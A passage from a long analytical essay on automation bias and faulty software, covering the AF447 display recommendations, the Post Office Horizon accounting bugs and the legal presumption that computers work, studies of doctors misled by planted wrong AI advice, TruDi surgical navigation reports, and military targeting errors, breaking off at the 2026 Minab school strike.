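Both companies announced appeals. Statement's *Air France and Airbus Found Guilty over Fatal 2009 Rio Crash* (2026) reported Air France's decision on the day of the verdict. Airbus said in a press release, *AF447 Flight* (2026), that it would take the legal questions to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, and pointed out that the conviction contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the public prosecutors' position.

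### Recommendations on the displays

The BEA's final report made five recommendations on these displays, all to EASA:

- review whether the flight director's bars should return only after a pilot's action;
- make the bars disappear, or give appropriate guidance, when the stall warning sounds;
- study a dedicated message for failures such as blocked speed probes;
- decide when a visual stall warning should be compulsory alongside the sound;
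- review how the stall warning works when measured speeds are very low.

A year earlier, the BEA had asked EASA and its American counterpart to consider requiring a display of the angle of attack. When the final report came out in July 2012, the measures already in force dealt with probes, procedures and training, and included none of these display changes. Air France, for example, had added simulator sessions on unreliable airspeed that included high-altitude flight in alternate law and stall warnings. European law required EASA to tell the BEA what it was doing about the recommendations.

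EASA had already addressed a related danger in December 2010, when it directed crews to wait until the speeds had been consistent for 30 seconds before re-engaging the autopilot. Two blocked probes can give the same false speed, and an autopilot re-engaged at that point could pitch the aircraft violently. On flight 447, the flight director's bars had returned once the speeds were consistent for only about one second.

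## Post Office Horizon: accounts that branch managers could not check

Horizon is the computer system that branches of the Post Office, a state-owned British company, have used for sales and accounts since about 2000. It sometimes showed a shortfall, meaning that a branch held less money than it should, when nothing was missing. The Post Office made branch managers pay these sums. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office and other authorities prosecuted more than 900 people based on Horizon's figures, and innocent people went to prison.

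Horizon showed shortfalls that branch managers, officially called subpostmasters, could not explain but often paid. The Post Office's investigators and prosecutors took the same shortfalls as proof of theft or false accounting. Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, held records that could have settled many of these disputes. Managers could not see these records, although the Post Office could ask for them.

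The most detailed account of how Horizon went wrong comes from *Bates v Post Office*, a lawsuit by 555 managers. The judge set out his technical findings in the High Court's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019).

### How Horizon calculated a shortfall

Horizon replaced paper accounts. It grew out of a failed project to pay welfare benefits by card, and eventually handled about six million transactions a day. It recorded each one as two matching entries. When a branch sold a book of stamps for £8.40, for example, the recorded cash rose by £8.40 and the recorded stock of stamps fell by the same amount. At any moment the branch should therefore have held

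expected cash = opening cash + cash received − cash paid out

At the end of each trading period, the manager counted the cash. If the total was below the expected figure, the difference was a shortfall.

Because the count did not depend on Horizon's data, it did reveal a discrepancy, but it could not show what had caused it. Someone might have stolen money or given a customer too much, or Horizon might have recorded a transaction that never took place. To find the cause, someone had to compare the individual records with what had happened in the branch.

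Double-entry bookkeeping reveals an error in one column because the two sides no longer balance. If the software records a transaction twice, both entries are duplicated and the books still balance, so this check does not reveal the error.

### £8,000 recorded as £32,000

In October 2015 the manager of the branch at Dalmellington in Scotland was transferring £8,000 in cash to an "outreach" branch, a part-time service in a place too small for a full post office. Horizon had earlier logged the manager out automatically without properly closing a task, which stayed on a list of unfinished ones. The manager logged in again and recorded the delivery. Horizon used that list to determine whether it had finished, and because the old task was still there, it left the delivery screen open. The manager pressed "enter" three more times, and each time Horizon recorded the same £8,000 again and printed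 another receipt.

The table shows the effect on the receiving branch's account, on the assumption that the branch already held £2,000.

| | What happened | What Horizon recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Cash already in the branch | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Cash delivered | £8,000 | £32,000 |
| Expected cash | £10,000 | £34,000 |
| Cash counted | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Shortfall | £0 | £24,000 |

Fujitsu then searched its files for deliveries with duplicate identification numbers and found 112 possible cases since 2010. Its support centre had received only one call about them, and neither company had realised that the software was at fault. At the trial, the Post Office's barrister suggested that an outsider could not have distinguished the bug from a person entering a delivery twice by mistake. The judge agreed, but thought that this helped the managers' case, because anyone who looked at the account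 would have seen what appeared to be human error.

### A loss left over from the year before

Another bug produced a false balance even when counter staff did nothing unusual. A branch could divide its cash and stock into units, and could hold a discrepancy in a "suspense account" until someone resolved it. In July 2011 Fujitsu changed how it archived old records. By mistake, some suspense records from late 2010, for units that branches had since deleted, stayed in the table Horizon used to build each branch's trading statement. Horizon reused the labels for trading periods every year, so when the same period came round in 2011, it used the old amount as the new opening balance.

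At one branch this created a loss of £9,799.88. The manager would have owed that sum even if they had accounted for every sale of the current year. Another branch gained about £3,100, and Fujitsu eventually identified 14 affected branches.

The two branches with the largest errors reported them to the Post Office. It wrote off the amounts but did not ask Fujitsu to investigate, and the error came back a year later. Fujitsu received a report on 25 February 2013, and its engineers had found the cause by 28 February. They could do this because they had the audit trail, a log of the branch's transactions, which gave the correct balance when added to the previous period's statement. The judge concluded that Credence, the management database the Post Office preferred to rely on, would have been wrong. A Post Office investigator who checked the manager's figure against it would have been comparing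 two outputs with a common source.

### Did the corrections solve the problem?

The Post Office argued that such errors were mostly "transient", because its staff detected them and issued corrections. The record gives this some support. Managers or the Post Office had corrected 108 of the 112 possible Dalmellington cases at the time, and the judge found no evidence that any manager ultimately had to pay for that bug.

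These examples prove that Horizon could create large false shortfalls, but not that a false shortfall led to any particular conviction. However, we know the exact sums only because somebody eventually traced the cause. If nobody traced a bug, the Post Office had no reason to issue a correction, and the manager remained liable for the shortfall.

The Post Office's expert witness also claimed that Horizon could easily detect a mismatch between cash sent and cash received. The judge rejected this because Horizon had failed to detect the repeated deliveries. The Post Office did not review the last four cases thoroughly. It decided that entries of £25,000 and £2,500 were not instances of the bug, partly because the two branches had not complained. It does not appear to have asked their managers or used the audit data.

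Even the Post Office's expert accepted strong evidence of 12 bugs that had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts, while the managers' expert put the number at 29. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists 29 faults or groups of faults between 1999 and 2018, though the judge found that at least five could not have affected a branch's balance. According to the *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, he concluded that the version used until 2010 "was not remotely robust".

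### What a manager could do about a shortfall

A manager could recount the cash, look for mislaid receipts and print reports of the branch's transactions. But the reports came from Horizon, so they repeated any false entry. A manager who remembered every cash delivery might spot a duplicate, but managers had no way to investigate a suspected error in the archiving software.

The Post Office held managers liable for shortfalls and required them to declare their accounts before starting the next trading period. Many paid from their savings or borrowed the money. Others, hoping the error would correct itself, signed false statements that the cash was present, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. Both responses hid the discrepancy. Once a manager had paid, the account balanced, and the Post Office had one fewer sign that its software was faulty.

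Managers who asked for help often made no progress. Many later testified that the Post Office's helpline had told them nobody else had the problem. But one bug, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, had probably existed since 2000. It could record a transfer of cash between two units twice. In February 2006 a Fujitsu engineer, Anne Chambers, wrote that the underlying problem had "been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". The judge found no sign that anyone had told the managers.

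The helpline's staff may have believed what they told branch managers, but it did great harm. Managers who thought no one else had the same problem had good reason to suspect themselves or their staff. The Therac-25's manufacturer similarly left hospitals with only their own cases to explain when it told them that it knew of no other overdoses.

A bug in 2010 made some branches' records disagree with the central accounts. If a manager began to close a trading period, cancelled, and then closed it in the same session, an existing discrepancy disappeared from the branch's screen but remained in the central accounts. The manager got no explicit warning and could think a debt had gone when the central accounts still showed it. The bug affected about 60 branches.

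While correcting the damage, Fujitsu inserted an entry directly into one branch's accounts. For years the Post Office had denied that anyone outside a branch could alter its accounts, though it later conceded that Fujitsu could. In court, the case against a manager often rested on the assumption that only people in the branch could have created the records. This one authorised correction shows that the assumption was false, although it does not show that remote changes caused other shortfalls. A defendant who was told that remote changes were impossible would not have known to ask for a record of them.

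### How the Post Office interpreted the same figures

When the Post Office suspected a manager, it sent auditors to count the branch's cash and stock and compare the total with Horizon's figure. The auditors could confirm that the manager had counted correctly, but could not tell whether Horizon was right. Post Office investigators then built the case, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself.

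A particular shortfall reported by an accounting system may be false even if the system handles millions of transactions correctly and is reasonable to trust in daily business. If one transaction in ten million produced a false shortfall, a system handling six million transactions a day on 300 days a year would produce 180 false shortfalls a year. Investigators saw the accounts that failed to balance, not a random sample of transactions, and among those accounts the share of software errors could be high even though the software was nearly always right.

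The number of convictions should also have raised doubts. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. Most of those 90 came after trials of Horizon began in 1996. The average rose from about eight a year to more than 50. The Post Office could have supposed that Horizon was catching thieves whom paper accounts had missed, but it could have tested this by asking Fujitsu to rebuild a sample of disputed accounts from the audit data.

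Automation bias may explain why an investigator in the early years believed the balance over the manager. It explains the Post Office's later conduct less well, because by then both companies had plenty of evidence against Horizon. The Post Office knew about the suspense account bug in 2013. The judge was unaware of any acknowledgement of the 2010 bug before a lawyers' letter of July 2016. An organisation in that position has convictions, debts and its reputation to defend, motives that a simulator experiment with students does not reproduce.

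The Post Office continued to defend Horizon in court. The High Court's main judgment (2019) records that it asked the judge to step down during the trial. He refused, and later called its position "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". *Denialism*, by the barrister Paul Marshall (2020), quotes the remark.

### The presumption that the computer was working

English law made it harder for managers to challenge the figures. Criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly "unless there is evidence to the contrary", in the words of the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The prosecution still has to prove guilt, but it has to prove that the computer worked only if the defence first produces some evidence that it didn't.

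Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone who relied on computer evidence to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been working properly at the relevant times, and that any faults had not affected its output. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews English law, and the common-law presumption then applied. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and human rights lawyer, described this history to the House of Lords in February 2026 and argued that the change had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

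To challenge Horizon's figures, a defendant needed evidence of a fault, but the prosecutor, the Post Office, and its supplier, Fujitsu, held that evidence. At Dalmellington, it was a set of duplicate numbers in Fujitsu's files. For the suspense account, it was an old record in a table that no manager could open. Fujitsu also kept incident tickets and a log of known errors, but a manager who did not know these existed could hardly ask for them.

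The presumption is easier to defend for a simple device such as a clock, which anyone can check against another clock. A bug that appears only after a particular sequence of keystrokes leaves the rest of the system working normally, so the fact that Horizon worked in other branches, or in the same branch the next day, was weak evidence that it had handled the disputed transaction correctly.

### Should the presumption go?

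The main argument for keeping some form of presumption is practical. In Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, the justice minister Baroness Levitt says that courts receive computer evidence every day, including text messages, emails, medical records and printouts from the vehicle licensing agency. If prosecutors had to prove each time that the phone or database worked, she says, the criminal courts could come to a standstill. She accepts that the presumption can put an "enormous obstacle" in a defendant's way, and sees a stronger case for change where a conviction rests solely or mainly on computer evidence.

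This is a good objection to restoring section 69 unchanged, as Chakrabarti first proposed. The old test may also not have been enough. Lord Beamish, a longstanding campaigner for the managers, told the Lords about a postmistress whose conviction had just been overturned (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, 2026). The Post Office had prosecuted her in 1998, when section 69 was still in force. If her case depended on computer records, the test did not protect her. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that both section 69 and the presumption were out of date.

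In March 2026 Chakrabarti proposed a narrower rule, which Parallel Parliament also published. It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence in any of three situations:

- nobody challenges it;
- in the court's view, nobody could reasonably challenge it;
- the court is reasonably satisfied that it is reliable.

This answers most of Levitt's objection, because an undisputed text message would need no proof. Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner for the managers, added that other countries already demand more. He cited a letter in which the minister said that French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, German systems must meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process of authentication. Arbuthnot said the courts in those countries had kept working. The comparison shows that stricter rules are workable, but not how thoroughly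 judges there apply them.

The narrower rule would still not give a defendant access to the system or its records. In the part of the debate that Parallel Parliament lists under Lord Beamish, Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, asked how someone could dispute a computer's output without seeing the system that produced it. A manager who could say only "I did not take the money" might not persuade a court that the challenge was reasonable. Any replacement for the presumption would work better if it also required the prosecution to hand over error logs, records of remote changes and the underlying transaction data. In a case like Horizon, that duty might matter more than the wording of the presumption.

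### Where reform stands

The Ministry of Justice invited evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025. When the Lords debated the narrower rule on 10 March 2026, Arbuthnot said he had the impression that Levitt meant to address the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases. He was willing to give her the benefit of the doubt but objected that this would leave the presumption in place. He also asked about the civil courts, which those rules do not cover. Chakrabarti withdrew her proposal, hoping that new rules would follow.

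The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026). In September 2026 the ministry's web page was still labelled "closed call for evidence", which suggests that the ministry had not yet published a response. The presumption therefore appears to remain in force.

Parliament quashed the old convictions through an Act of May 2024. The public inquiry published Volume 1 of its final report in July 2025, and no later volume appears to have followed by the autumn of 2026. The Cabinet Office last updated its list of the inquiry's recommendations, *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026), in October 2026. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes a slow and adversarial process for claiming compensation.

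A similar dispute has begun over Capture, the accounting software that some branches used before Horizon. It ran on standalone computers, and Beamish told the Lords that it suffered from corrupted floppy disks and faulty programming. The government has agreed to compensate Capture users. But Beamish said in March 2026 that the Post Office had chosen to oppose the appeal when the first Capture conviction went to the Court of Appeal. The convicted manager had already died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

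## Doctors shown wrong AI output

Post Office branch managers could not see the records that would have explained a false shortfall. A doctor who reads a scan with AI can usually see the scan and compare the AI's suggestion with their own reading. This comparison checks the AI's interpretation but not the scan itself. If the scan were filed under the wrong patient's name, both readings would be based on the wrong scan.

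Researchers have tested how well doctors catch wrong AI advice by deliberately including errors in it. Doctors accept many of the errors, and experience only partly prevents this. These results alone don't show whether the AI does more harm than good, because correct advice also fixes doctors' mistakes, and the experiments contain far more wrong advice than a hospital should tolerate.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

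In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard score for how suspicious it looks. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves and made 12 of the 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
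|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did better than the others, but even they gave the wrong category more often than the right one.

The suggestions were right 70% of the time. Over all 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time, so they would have done better to copy every suggestion. The very experienced radiologists were right about 71% of the time, roughly the same as if they had copied every suggestion. Both groups had trouble telling right suggestions from wrong ones, rejecting some that were right and accepting many that were wrong.

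### Misled, or simply not helped

A doctor who gives a wrong answer after wrong AI advice might have made the same mistake without it. The AI has done harm only if the doctor would otherwise have been right. To find out, researchers need to know what the doctor would have concluded alone, but Dratsch and colleagues' percentages all come from readings with a suggestion on the screen.

*Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions*, a paper on how physicians respond to AI advice, describes a 2003 study by Tsai and colleagues in which physicians read electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Compared with reading unaided, they were more accurate with correct computer advice and far less accurate with wrong advice, so at least some of them must have given up correct readings. The same paper reports a 2004 mammogram study by Alberdi and colleagues, in which experienced physicians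 failed to overrule wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases. Those cases could include cancers they would have missed without a computer.

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, both on their own and with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but the study also found a 7% rate of automation bias, defined as changing a correct first estimate after wrong advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, although it seemed to make their effects worse.

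The 7% looks small compared with the failures on mammograms mainly because it leaves out everyone who was wrong to begin with. A count of reversals can also miss smaller effects. Suppose a pathologist who would have put the share of tumour cells at 30% sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 40%. The pathologist has rejected the AI's answer but still moved towards it. Psychologists call this pull towards a number someone has already seen *anchoring*.

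Wrong advice from a colleague might lead doctors to make mistakes similar to those caused by wrong AI output, though a colleague would probably advise on far fewer patients. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice labelled as AI lower in quality, but inaccurate advice made the physicians' diagnoses worse under either label.

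### Trained physicians and flawed ChatGPT advice

A doctor can compare an AI's suggestion about a scan with the scan itself, but has to check a language model's fluent written diagnosis against medical knowledge and the patient's notes.

The medical newsletter AI-Rx describes a randomised trial with physicians who had first taken a course in AI literacy. Each physician worked through six diagnostic cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, then accept, change or reject them. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. Those physicians averaged 73.3% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the others. The newsletter gives the difference as 14 percentage points rather than 11.6, possibly because of a statistical adjustment. The physicians shown errors also got their first-choice diagnosis right less often, by 18.3 percentage points.

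These averages understate the effect of each error, because three of the six suggestions were sound for both groups. If both groups did equally well on those three, the planted errors lowered average accuracy on the other three by about 23 points.

Both groups had ChatGPT, so the gap is not a reduction "from AI exposure", as AI-Rx calls it. The trial compared wrong advice with right advice, and the gap combines harm from the errors with the loss of help that the other physicians received. A physician who would have scored 73.3% without ChatGPT lost nothing by seeing the errors. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial had no untrained group for comparison and doesn't support the newsletter's conclusion that education cannot solve the problem. It does show that a course and the freedom to reject the advice are not enough to solve it.

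### When right advice outweighs wrong advice

Suppose a doctor working alone gets 800 of 1,000 cases right. An AI gets 900 right, and its mistakes are unrelated to the doctor's. When one is right and the other wrong, the doctor switches to the AI's answer half the time.

| Doctor's own judgement | AI's advice | Cases | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 720 | 720 |
| Wrong | Right | 180 | 90 |
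| Right | Wrong | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 850 |

The AI corrects 90 mistakes and causes 40, so the doctor gets 50 more cases right than before. Of the 150 patients who get a wrong diagnosis, 40 would have got a correct one without the AI. In another 90 cases, the doctor rejects good advice.

If a doctor has accuracy *d*, an AI has accuracy *a*, and the doctor switches to the AI's answer in a share *s* of the disagreements where one of them is right, the advice corrects a wrong answer in a proportion *a*(1 − *d*)*s* of all cases and makes a right answer wrong in (1 − *a*)*ds*. The first proportion is larger only when *a* is greater than *d*, so a doctor who switches equally often after right and wrong advice benefits only from an AI more accurate than they are. For example, a doctor who gets 800 of 1,000 cases right alone would get 700 right with a 60% accurate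 AI if they switched in half of these disagreements.

A doctor who can tell good advice from bad does better. If the doctor still accepts half of the right corrections but only a quarter of the wrong ones, the AI helps whenever it is right more than two times in three. Training that makes doctors warier of all advice can backfire, because it would lose some of the 90 corrections as well as prevent some of the 40 new mistakes.

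The example counts every mistake as equally serious. In the first version, the AI does more harm than good if a new mistake is on average more than 2.25 times (90 ÷ 40) as serious as a corrected one. That could happen if the AI mostly corrected false alarms but sometimes persuaded the doctor to dismiss a cancer.

The benefits of AI are well established in some uses. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* reports that, in an analysis of 43 clinical trials, colonoscopies with AI revealed more polyps than conventional ones. Colonoscopy suits this kind of help because the doctor can look straight at any spot the AI marks, so a false alarm usually takes little time to check. Polyps the AI misses are more of a concern, because a doctor who watches only for the marks will overlook them. Finding more polyps also doesn't by itself prove that patients live longer.

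### Heart sounds and an AI that got worse

Most experiments keep the AI's error rate fixed, but a hospital's AI may become less reliable after a software update or a change of equipment. A trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 tested whether doctors would notice. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), a commentary on the trial, reports that 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability fell in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block of cases, the researchers also mismatched the sounds and the visual cues.

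The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, while 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly. Some of the extra 12 may have noticed earlier and seen no reason to mention it, and others may have started to doubt the system only when asked.

Neely writes, fairly, that the physicians did not reliably override the AI, though they overrode it more often than not. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so every correct answer contradicted it, and 58% of the answers were correct. In the first block the physicians instead trusted the AI too little. It was right 90% of the time, so they would have done better by copying it than the 81% they scored.

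The 23-point fall also combines several effects. The physicians lost the help of a good AI, bad advice misled some of them, and the mismatched cues may have made the last cases harder to judge with or without AI. The trial tested one skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and few real systems fail so abruptly. The paper describes its results as initial evidence. But an abrupt failure should be easier to notice than a gradual one, so the low detection rate is worrying.

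### Does judging first help?

*Cognitive forcing* means making people form their own view before they see the AI's answer. It is an obvious remedy for the "looking but not seeing" found in the simulator studies.

In the heart-sound trial, having physicians make their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer did not improve their performance. In the last block, physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The two groups had only 48 physicians in total, so this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it does not support the idea that judging first is enough to protect patients.

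One possible reason is that a doctor who judges first can see that the AI disagrees, but still has to decide who is right. As an arithmetic example, a doctor might be right 75% of the time when choosing between normal and abnormal, and use an AI whose errors are unrelated to the doctor's.

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements in 20 cases | Share of disagreements in which the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
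| 90% | 6 | 75% |
| 60% | 9 | 33% |
| 50% | 10 | 25% |
| 0% | 15 | 0% |

While the AI is 90% accurate, a doctor who disagrees with it should usually defer to it. If the AI gets worse without the doctor realising, deferring becomes a mistake, and judging the case before seeing the AI's answer does not prevent it. The best clue is that the doctor and the AI disagree more often. But a rise from six to nine disagreements in 20 cases could easily be chance, and a busy doctor may not be counting.

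A hospital could detect the same deterioration by counting disagreements. Over 2,000 cases, the number would rise from about 600 to 900, far more than chance would explain. Someone would then have to find out whether the AI, the doctors or the mix of patients had changed. This gives hospitals a reason to record first judgements even if making them doesn't improve individual decisions. The trial's researchers also favour monitoring by the organisation, which can see patterns across thousands of decisions.

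Neely suggests that organisations also plant known errors and measure how many their reviewers catch. In the life-support simulator, students who saw the aid fail once then checked it more carefully, so planted errors might train doctors as well as test them. Hospitals would have to make sure no planted error affected a patient's treatment.

Without such measures, most of the burden falls on the individual doctor. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, quotes a 2024 policy of the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors: "The physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI". The policy also acknowledges that a doctor may be unable to explain how the system reached its recommendation. Ashoo, a physician, doubts that doctors can reliably verify AI output. The experiments support that doubt in cases where doctors can check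 the AI's answer only against their own judgement of a difficult question.

### Explanations and stated accuracy

An explanation could help a doctor who disagrees with an AI decide whether the AI is right. If the AI labels a mole malignant because its border is irregular, the doctor can check the border. But a persuasive explanation can come with a wrong answer as easily as with a right one.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI that assessed skin conditions and explained its reasoning in plain language. Among laypeople, explanations from a language model improved diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If both figures are percentage points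 from the same baseline, the explanations improved laypeople's accuracy overall only if the AI was right more than about 62% of the time.

The physicians did not follow this pattern, perhaps because they knew enough to check the reasons against the picture, whereas laypeople could judge little more than how sensible the reasons sounded. If so, explanations are most dangerous for the people who most need them, and a doctor working outside their own specialty may be closer to a layperson than to an expert.

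*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) reports a controlled study of 272 people that compared five ways of telling users how accurate an AI is. Showing how the AI had performed on earlier cases like the current one improved users' decisions, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. Stating the system's overall accuracy, the most common approach, did not improve decisions.

An AI's overall accuracy is the same figure for every patient, so it can't help a doctor decide which suggestions to doubt. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of X-rays but on only 55% of blurred ones. A doctor who knows the second figure has a reason to look harder at a blurred X-ray. Lee and See called this specificity, meaning trust that depends on the particular function or situation. The AI's confidence score for a case is more specific than its overall accuracy, but it comes from the same model as the answer, so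 the two can be wrong together. A record of past results instead compares the model's answers with what doctors later found to be true.

The participants in Wang's study made better decisions but did not report understanding the system better. Hospitals would therefore have to measure the effect on decisions, since asking doctors whether they found the information helpful might not reveal it. They would also need confirmed diagnoses for enough similar patients. Such a record covers only past cases, so it would have misled the physicians in the heart-sound trial until someone added the new failures.

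### TruDi: disputed positions in sinus surgery

Experimenters know which advice was wrong because they planted the errors, but after a real operation, people may disagree about whether the software was wrong.

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during operations such as sinus surgery. The sinuses lie close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, which supply the brain with blood. A surgeon can compare the screen with the view from an endoscope, a thin camera, but the camera cannot show what is behind bone. The medical device company Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to TruDi.

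Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a special report from February 2026, counted the unconfirmed reports about TruDi that the FDA, the US regulator, had received. In about three years on the market before the change, there were seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards there were at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, most of them when TruDi allegedly gave the surgeon the wrong position for an instrument. Reportedly, one patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and in another case the surgeon punctured the base of the skull.

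Two patients had strokes, and both have sued in Texas. Erin Ralph's lawsuit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon in June 2022 and that he injured a carotid artery. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he had no idea he was near it. The same surgeon operated on Donna Fernihough in May 2023, and her lawsuit alleges that one of her carotid arteries "blew". It also claims that Acclarent set a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology, and that the surgeon had warned the company of unresolved problems. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' allegations or establish whether the surgeon gave that warning. Acclarent paid him more than $550,000 in consulting fees from 2014 to 2024.

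Acclarent denies the allegations and says that it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the system, its AI and any alleged injury. It says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong.

The number of reports rose about ninefold, from fewer than three a year to about 25. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that AI was the cause. If surgeons used TruDi in nine times as many operations, the rate per operation would not have changed. Hospitals may also have reported more problems once they heard of others. The FDA warns that reports often lack detail and that several may describe one incident.

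Some reports may not describe a fault in the AI. According to at least 16 reports, Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found only one missed event, and it attributed some of the others to data display problems. This is the manufacturer's own judgement, and it declined to explain every incident fully. But a display fault can mislead a doctor as badly as an AI fault, and the person filing the report may be unable to tell them apart.

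According to an Acclarent post that Reuters cites, TruDi's AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. But the alleged errors mostly concern where the instrument was, so anyone blaming the AI would have to show how it affected the displayed position.

In September 2023 Acclarent began a recall of TruDi because one version of the software showed the tips of certain curettes (scraping instruments) in the wrong place. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists damage to the base of the skull and leaks of cerebrospinal fluid among the possible consequences. Acclarent told customers to stop using those curettes with the system until they had installed a new version. The FDA gave the cause as a "software design change" and did not mention AI. The recall confirms that a software fault could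 mislead surgeons in the way the reports describe, but not that AI was responsible. It also does not explain the two strokes, because the fault involved curettes and both patients were having a balloon procedure.

A trial of TruDi with and without the AI could have measured the AI's effect before surgeons relied on it. But American rules do not require tests on patients for most AI-enabled devices, and manufacturers can instead cite an earlier device that had no AI. To investigate a single operation, investigators would need the software version, a log of the positions shown on the screen, and scans showing where the injury was. They could then run the same data through the software with the AI switched off. These records could help show whether the software misled the surgeon, as Fujitsu's audit trail could have helped show whether software errors caused a branch manager's shortfalls.

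Ralph tried to obtain evidence from Acclarent before suing, and a trial court ordered the company to give a deposition and produce documents (eDiscovery Today, *Mandamus Relief Granted for Presuit Deposition and Production Order*, 2024). In June 2024 a Texas appeals court told the trial court to withdraw that order and reject her petition, and ordered her to pay the costs (Walker, *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, 2024). The appeals court decided only whether the company had to give evidence before a lawsuit, not whether TruDi had caused her injuries. Both patients' lawsuits were still under way in February 2026, and protective orders kept some of the evidence from the public.

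## The Minab school strike: targeting software and outdated intelligence

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both men on board. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because its flight path met the program's criteria for one. The battery's crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had failed. The crew could not tell a friendly aircraft with a fault from a missile.

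A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found that the crew had about one minute to decide. They were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

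In a 2005 report on the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system was largely automatic and that its operators were "trained to trust the system's software". This makes sense for a battery under heavy missile attack, but in 2003 there were far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles in the sky, so any single alarm was more likely to be false.

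The Patriot crew had a minute to decide and believed they were under attack. In 2026, US forces struck a school in the Iranian town of Minab while relying on a military record that had been wrong for about a decade. The school had stood in the same place for years.

### The strike and its casualties

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. The staff had just announced that the school was closing because of the war, and many parents had not yet arrived to collect their children. US forces were attacking a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps next to the school. Just Security reports that fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to operate in this war.

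Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. In April the Minab prosecutor gave a final count of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child.

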